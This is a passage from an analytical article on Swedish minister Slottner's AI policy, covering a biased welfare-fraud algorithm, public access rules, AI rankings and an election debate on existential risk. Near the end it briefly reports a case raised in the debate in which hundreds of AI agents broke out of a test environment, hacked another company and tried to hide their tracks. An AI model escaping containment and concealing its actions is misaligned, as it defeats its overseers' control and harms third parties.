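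Leijonram asked whether the state was leaving too much responsibility to individual agencies, and warned that without common direction they would judge similar questions differently. He also doubted that having a human at the end of the process is always enough. A new case officer may trust a bad suggestion from an AI system that an experienced one might see through. He did not oppose Slottner's policy, and IMY took part in both the workshop and the Svea assistant.

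### The Social Insurance Agency's algorithm

The strongest challenge to Slottner's confidence is an algorithm the Social Insurance Agency introduced in 2013. It used machine learning to give risk scores to parents who applied for temporary parental benefit, which compensates them for staying home with a sick child. A high enough score led to an investigation.

In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of how the algorithm chose people. They had obtained data on more than 6,000 applicants it flagged in 2017 and, with support from eight academic experts, tested the data for unfairness. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the algorithm selected too many women, migrants, low earners and people without a university education.

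That alone could reflect real differences in how often people claim money wrongly. But the reporters also found that people in these groups who had done nothing wrong were more likely than others to come under suspicion, which is much harder to justify. The data were seven years old by then, and the agency may have changed the model since. Outsiders could not tell, because the agency refused to disclose even basic facts about how it had trained its algorithms.

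Amnesty International called the system clearly biased and said it violated people's rights to social security, equality and privacy. The agency denied wrongdoing. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, argued that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a human always makes the final decision. The agency told Computer Weekly that the system fully complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to a benefit would get it even if the algorithm flagged them.

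That defence overlooks what happens before a human eventually approves the claim. The investigations delayed payments, and the reporters describe parents who could not afford basic necessities.

The agency had also received several warnings. In 2016 a public committee on privacy described its methods as "citizen profiling". In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises it concluded that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally, and in 2020 its own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The agency rejected the inspectorate's conclusion and kept using the algorithm.

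IMY opened a case in June 2025, and its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* gives the journalists' article as one of the reasons. According to IMY's decision, the agency replied to IMY on 5 September that it had stopped using the risk profile a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case that November because the system was out of use and the risks had ceased. IMY therefore never ruled on whether the algorithm had broken the law, although Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Sweden 2025* treats the discrimination as established.

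The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the algorithm in order to assess the system's compliance with the AI Act. If so, it acted because of the prospect of a binding law, after three warnings had failed to persuade it. It had no plans to bring the algorithm back because it now received absence data from employers and expected those to give fairly good accuracy, so it may have needed better information more than risk scores.

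Most of the support Slottner listed for Östh would not have covered this system. The sandbox is for ideas that a public body has not yet put to use, and this algorithm had been running for over a decade. The guidelines are for generative AI, and the algorithm was not generative. The AI Act, which he left out, covers this kind of use much more directly.

No comment by Slottner on the algorithm has come to light. Lighthouse Reports and Computer Weekly do not quote him, and he did not bring it up with Östh. Another minister, Anna Tenje, was responsible for social insurance, which may explain his silence. But he had reason to take an interest, because within weeks of IMY opening its case he signed the decision asking the Social Insurance Agency to help plan the AI workshop, including the workshop's legal advice to others. An agency that has had to withdraw a system may give better advice afterwards,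 and Slottner could have told Östh what this agency had learned.

In his April speech Leijonram expected more cases of this kind, and IMY's review of the Public Employment Service followed seven months later.

### What the public can see

The reporters spent three years investigating the Social Insurance Agency. The agency refused nearly all of their dozens of requests for documents, and they went to court twice. It argued that openness would help fraudsters avoid detection. This is reasonable for the details of a scoring model, but the agency also refused to release information it had already published in its annual reports. Applicants did not know that an algorithm had flagged them, so they could hardly challenge it.

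Other agencies also write little about such matters. Hill and Ovesson (2025), in *Medborgare eller kund?*, searched the passages about AI in 22 agencies' 2024 annual reports for words connected with democracy and rights. They found only 15 instances, 11 of them in the Tax Agency's report. "Legally certain" and "sustainable" were the most common, with four each, while words for bias, ethics, rights and transparency did not occur.

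The count is a poor measure of how carefully the agencies work because, as Hill and Ovesson acknowledge, they may discuss these questions elsewhere. The researchers therefore also read 31 other documents on AI. Some discussed risks, but most described how agencies introduce the technology and what it does for efficiency. A guide to chatbots calls their users "customers". The researchers object that a wrong answer from an agency is more than poor customer service, because it can make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

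Eight participants from voluntary organisations also said that agencies tend to invite them late, as testers, when they would rather help shape the tools. The participants had volunteered to take part and knew a lot about AI, so they do not represent civil society as a whole. Still, their complaint resembles Östh's complaint about staff influence, which Slottner did not answer.

On 3 September 2026, ten days before the election, the government ordered an inquiry into how the principle of public access (*offentlighetsprincipen*) should apply when agencies use AI, according to Regeringen's *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI* (2026). The principle is a constitutional right to see documents held by public bodies, and AI makes it less clear what counts as a document. If a case officer asks a chatbot to summarise a file, the prompt and the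 summary might be official documents that anyone can request, or they might be working notes, which normally are not. People can also request compilations of data that an agency can produce by simple means, which could cover far more material when the agency has AI.

Clear answers would help both officials and applicants. They might not have helped the reporters much, because the Social Insurance Agency relied on secrecy. Secrecy is an exception to the principle, and an agency can invoke that exception however clearly a document is defined. Any proposals will go to the government that took office in December, which does not include Slottner.

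## Did he describe Sweden as ahead of other countries or behind them?

Slottner said both. He tended to call Sweden a leader when talking about technology in general or about one field, such as health care. When talking about AI as a whole, he usually said that Sweden had fallen behind or that it wanted to lead.

After the AI Commission delivered its roadmap in November 2024, Slottner made his frankest admission, that "Sweden missed important opportunities in the early stages of the AI revolution" while other countries advanced rapidly (Computer Weekly, *Swedish commission delivers roadmap to drive artificial intelligence reforms*). He added that Sweden had to become a leading technology country again. A year later, he wrote that Sweden's future prosperity depended on its "continuing to be a pioneer in new technology" (translated; Finansdepartementet, *Svar på fråga 2025/26:219 av Rashid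 Farivar (SD)*, 2025).

These two statements are hard to reconcile, because Slottner implied in the first that Sweden had lost its position and in the second that it still held it. Sweden gained some ground in the rankings in between, but the occasions probably explain more of the difference. The first statement was a comment on a report that called for urgent action, and the second was the last line of a defence of the government's record.

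In the English version of Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden’s AI Strategy* (2026), the foreword Slottner signed with Kristersson in February 2026 calls Sweden "in many ways a leader in the digital economy" and the world's second most innovative country. The foreword is more cautious about AI. The two ministers promise to work hard for a leading role and warn that good past results do not guarantee success. In the accompanying press release, Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking*, Slottner likewise says that Sweden "aims to be a leader in AI".

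Slottner made his boldest claim in his greeting to the new AI centre at Karolinska Institutet, which the university published in April 2026. He said that Sweden "is a world leader in artificial intelligence for healthcare and life sciences". The university quotes no evidence for this. The AI strategy lists machine learning, language models, computer vision and AI security as fields where Swedish research leads the world. It does not include health care, though he may still be right.

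### Top ten in what?

The strategy aims for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI countries, but it does not name the ranking. It is most likely the Global AI Index, which the British media company Tortoise started and which now carries the name of *The Observer*. Smart City Korea's *Goal to enter the Top 10 of the Global AI Index* (2026), a South Korean item on the strategy, names that index in its headline. AI Sweden had also proposed, in its own earlier strategy, that the country reach the top ten of the index by 2025, from 17th place at the time.

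According to SME News' *Saudi Arabia Top Global Government Strategy Index for AI Rankings*, an earlier edition of the index covered more than 60 countries and combined more than 100 indicators in seven areas: government strategy, research, development, talent, infrastructure, operating environment and commercial activity.

Sweden then moved away from AI Sweden's target, falling seven places to 25th out of 83 countries in September 2024, according to TechSverige's *AI development soars, Sweden plummets* (2024). Around the turn of 2025–26 it had risen to 19th, according to IVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences. If this is the right index, the government was aiming to climb nine places.

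The government's goal of reaching the top ten has no index or date attached. The Swedish foreword, published by Regeringskansliet, says that Sweden will get there "in time" (*med tiden*), and the English version leaves those words out. AI Sweden's target had both an index and a date, so anyone could see that Sweden missed it. It would be much harder to show that Sweden had missed the government's goal.

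A country can rank high for innovation and lower for AI. The foreword does not name its innovation ranking either, but it is presumably the Global Innovation Index, from the UN's intellectual property agency. That index covers the whole economy and mostly measures countries relative to their size, so a small country can do very well on it with telecoms equipment, medicines and trucks. Magnus Tyreman, a member of the AI Commission, told Computer Weekly that Sweden was trailing in cloud services, new software and connectivity, and was furthest behind in AI.

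Sweden's results in AI are also uneven. Its weakest area in the 2024 index was government strategy, where it came 57th, just behind Vietnam. Companies did better. IVA's president, Sylvia Schwaag Serger, cites a Stanford University ranking that puts Sweden fourth for private venture capital in AI, and says that Swedish businesses invested SEK 40 billion in developing AI in 2024. But Schwaag Serger thinks Sweden still lags far behind many countries in what its government prioritises, including the use of AI in the public sector.

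Government strategy may also be the easiest part of the index to improve. In the edition SME News describes, Saudi Arabia came first in that category with full marks on every criterion. A government can write a strategy in a year, while training researchers or building an industry takes much longer. Sweden's February 2026 strategy could therefore raise its ranking before any agency has become better at using AI.

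The goal closest to Slottner's own job, to be best in the world at using AI in public administration, has no obvious ranking. None of the seven areas covers how well public bodies use AI. The English foreword uses the softer phrase "world-leading" instead of "best in the world". Digg and the Post and Telecom Authority are to follow up the strategy every year, so they will have to find a way to measure progress toward this goal.

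### The Commission's diagnosis and the wait for a strategy

The AI Commission was much blunter than the foreword. Its chair, Svanberg, said that Sweden had fallen in international comparisons because the public and private sectors had invested and developed too little. The Commission wanted the government to go into "crisis mode", with a task force under the prime minister's office. It also wanted the government to spend an extra €1.5 billion over five years, several times the size of the AI and data package that followed.

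Tyreman said that Sweden might be ahead of many parts of Europe but was far behind the United States and China. Most of Slottner's statements don't make this distinction. On Tyreman's view, Sweden can accurately be called a leader or a laggard, and a minister can choose either description by choosing which countries to compare it with. Slottner's argument is about agencies and municipalities, so the most useful comparison would be with public administrations elsewhere, since a country can be years behind in building AI models and still have tax officials who use them well. Neither Slottner nor Tyreman made that comparison in these statements.

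Slottner did not dispute the report's diagnosis. "We share the report's sense of urgency," he told Computer Weekly. His critics objected to what happened afterwards.

In November 2025, Rashid Farivar of the Sweden Democrats, whose party had agreed the AI budget with the government, asked Slottner which of the Commission's 75 proposals the government had started or carried out, which it was preparing and which it considered less urgent. Slottner gave examples of the first kind and said that many other questions were being prepared, but he did not name any proposal as less urgent. One of his examples was the research bill, which the government adopted in December 2024, within weeks of receiving the roadmap, so most of the bill must have been written before the roadmap arrived. In the action plan of February 2026, Regeringskansliet says that the measures take care of "large parts" (translated)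 of the Commission's proposals, and that the government decided most of them during 2025.

TechSverige had begun complaining before the roadmap existed. When Sweden fell to 25th place, TechSverige wrote that this proved "once again that slowness is not a success factor". It was referring to the inquiry into the EU's AI Act, which was not due to report until 30 September 2025. Until then, companies would not know which authority would supervise them or what kind of sandbox they could use.

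By February 2026 TechSverige was friendlier. It called the strategy a step in the right direction (TechSverige, 2026) and invited Slottner to discuss it at an event on 4 March, though its head, Åsa Zetterberg, said that success was not just a matter for politicians. AI Sweden (2026) also welcomed the goals, but its policy director, Mikael Ljungblom, said that achieving them would take courageous leadership and powerful investment. Both organisations want more AI in Sweden and could gain from more state money for it, so their doubts about the effort behind the goal are more informative than their support for it.

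The slow pace is also partly due to how Sweden is governed. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* found that Sweden had strong research and good data, but that independent agencies ran most AI initiatives and did not necessarily link them to a larger strategy. This is hard for a minister to change quickly, because Swedish ministers cannot give agencies orders on their own.

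### The risks of not using AI

In his answer to Malin Östh on 25 February 2026, before discussing safeguards, Slottner wrote that "there are risks with not using AI and new technology" (translated). He warned that if Sweden and its public administration fall behind in using and developing AI, other countries and actors may decide how it develops and which values shape it. He added that the state can help drive the development, given the right support and clear signals from the government.

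This argument is more ambitious than the one about saving staff time. It works only if countries that use and develop a lot of AI gain influence over what the technology becomes, countries that don't lose theirs, and Sweden still has some to lose. Since Östh had asked about AI in Swedish agencies, using more of it there must also increase Sweden's influence.

Having a say over AI depends less on leading in it than he suggests. The EU is well behind the United States in building AI, yet companies that want to sell there must follow its AI Act. According to the foreword itself, Swedish proposals influenced the EU's package of simpler rules in late 2025. Sweden achieved that through negotiation, and it seems unlikely that the number of AI tools at the Tax Agency played a part.

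Use alone gives a country even less. When a case officer starts using an American language model to summarise files, the company that built it has already decided what the model will refuse to do, which sources it was trained on and how it describes people. The officer's use brings the company income but does not change those decisions. If the agency later reorganises its work around the model, switching will be harder and the company's choices will matter more. In the February press release, Slottner said that greater use of new technology can "increase our technological independence with respect to other parts of the world". Greater use of a foreign model could just as well reduce that independence.

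Using AI can lead to influence. An agency with experience of AI knows what to demand from a supplier, and many agencies buying together can demand more than a single agency can. Officials who have seen a system fail can help write better standards, and according to the strategy, taking part in international standards work increases Sweden's technological and political influence.

Language models built on Swedish material offer the best support for Slottner's argument. According to the strategy, Swedish values and language use have more influence on what such models produce. The government had told the National Library to prepare for wider use of its own language models in the public sector, and had given it money to take part in the AI workshop. If agencies used those models, their demand would support development in Sweden, so using AI would also give the country more influence over it.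 Slottner did not mention this to Östh. The measures he listed for her were about helping agencies use AI, regardless of who had made it.

Sweden also pursues its foreign policy on AI through other channels. In a written answer to parliament on 7 September 2026, the foreign minister, Malmer Stenergard (2026), pointed to UN work on norms for safe AI and to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supply chains for new technology. Pax Silica is for leading technology nations. This gives Slottner's argument some support, because its members would have little interest in a country with nothing to offer. But their interest depends on a country's industry, not on how its municipalities write up their meetings.

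### "Then the race is already run"

Two days before that answer, Slottner took part in a debate on AI in *Ekots lördagsintervju*, Swedish Radio's Saturday interview programme. All eight parties in parliament took part in the debate, which was the last of three election specials on AI. The rest of the campaign hardly touched on the subject. *S: Feltänk att ha skärmfri skola under AI-omställningen* (Ruderstam, 2026), a report on the news site Omni, links to Swedish Radio's recording and focuses on a quarrel over whether young pupils should use AI.

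The wording below is Carl Heath's record of Slottner's remark, from his blog post of the same day, *Då är loppet redan kört* (Heath, 2026). Heath had asked the parties a question in the first of the three programmes.

The presenter, Erika Mårtensson, asked Slottner about researchers who describe AI as a threat to humanity's existence during the coming term of office. He disagreed with them. "If that were so, then the race is already run," he said, using a Swedish phrase (translated here) that means it is too late. He said AI was developing so fast elsewhere that it would be naive to think a single Swedish minister could influence China's government. He added that Unesco had agreed on guidelines for AI, but that it remained to be seen whether dictatorships would follow them.

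The question was about the next four years, so his answer does not show that he dismissed the longer-term danger. The strategy he had presented in February says that concerns about "future existential risks need to be taken seriously". But that sentence is in a passage about making digital services accessible to everyone, and the passage goes on to say that individuals need guidance on how to use AI. The risk is discussed there as a public worry to be addressed with information.

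Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology and one of the researchers behind the warnings, had appeared two weeks earlier. He puts the risk that things go really badly for humanity at a two-digit percentage and wanted to hear that the parties took it seriously. When Mårtensson asked who favoured a pause in developing the most powerful systems, only the Green Party's representative raised a hand.

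Heath does not think a pause is realistic either, and he calls Slottner's reply an honest one from a minister who knows what he controls. But he argues that Sweden can prepare for the risk even though it does not decide what the United States or China builds. Sweden cannot abolish pandemics, wars or financial crises, yet it still builds up the ability to detect them, limit the damage and recover. Heath also says nobody really took up the case Mårtensson had given the parties, in which hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment that summer, hacked into another company and tried to cover their tracks.

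He also noticed that the politicians talked about the state as a buyer of welfare technology and a provider of schooling, but not as an institution with power over people. Marie Eneman, who studies AI in the police, had wanted to ask how public oversight would keep up now that the police could use facial recognition in real time, but nobody put her question to the parties.

Four days after the debate, Ivar Arpi made a broader complaint in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar*, an article in the online magazine Kvartal. Arpi (2026) argues that Swedish politicians want to step on the accelerator while the AI companies themselves are asking for brakes. The companies warn that humans may lose control, he writes, but in the Swedish campaign the subject soon turns into a dispute about business conditions. Arpi was writing about politicians in general, but his description fits the foreword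 Slottner had signed, which states that "applying the brake when facing the future" has never been a recipe for success.

Slottner's February and September statements do not strictly contradict each other. In September he was talking about what one minister could do to stop a scenario he did not believe in. In February he was talking about what the whole Swedish state could do over time about the values in AI. Sweden could influence how a language model handles Swedish law without influencing what a Chinese company trains.

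The two statements support different conclusions, though. Slottner relied on Sweden's influence to argue for using more AI, but on its lack of influence when discussing what to do about the dangers. If development elsewhere is so fast that Sweden cannot affect it, other countries will decide how AI develops however much AI Swedish agencies use, and the February warning is much weaker. If Sweden can have some influence through the EU and international standards, as the strategy says, it can use the same channels to work on the most serious risks. Slottner's own mention of Unesco suggests this too.
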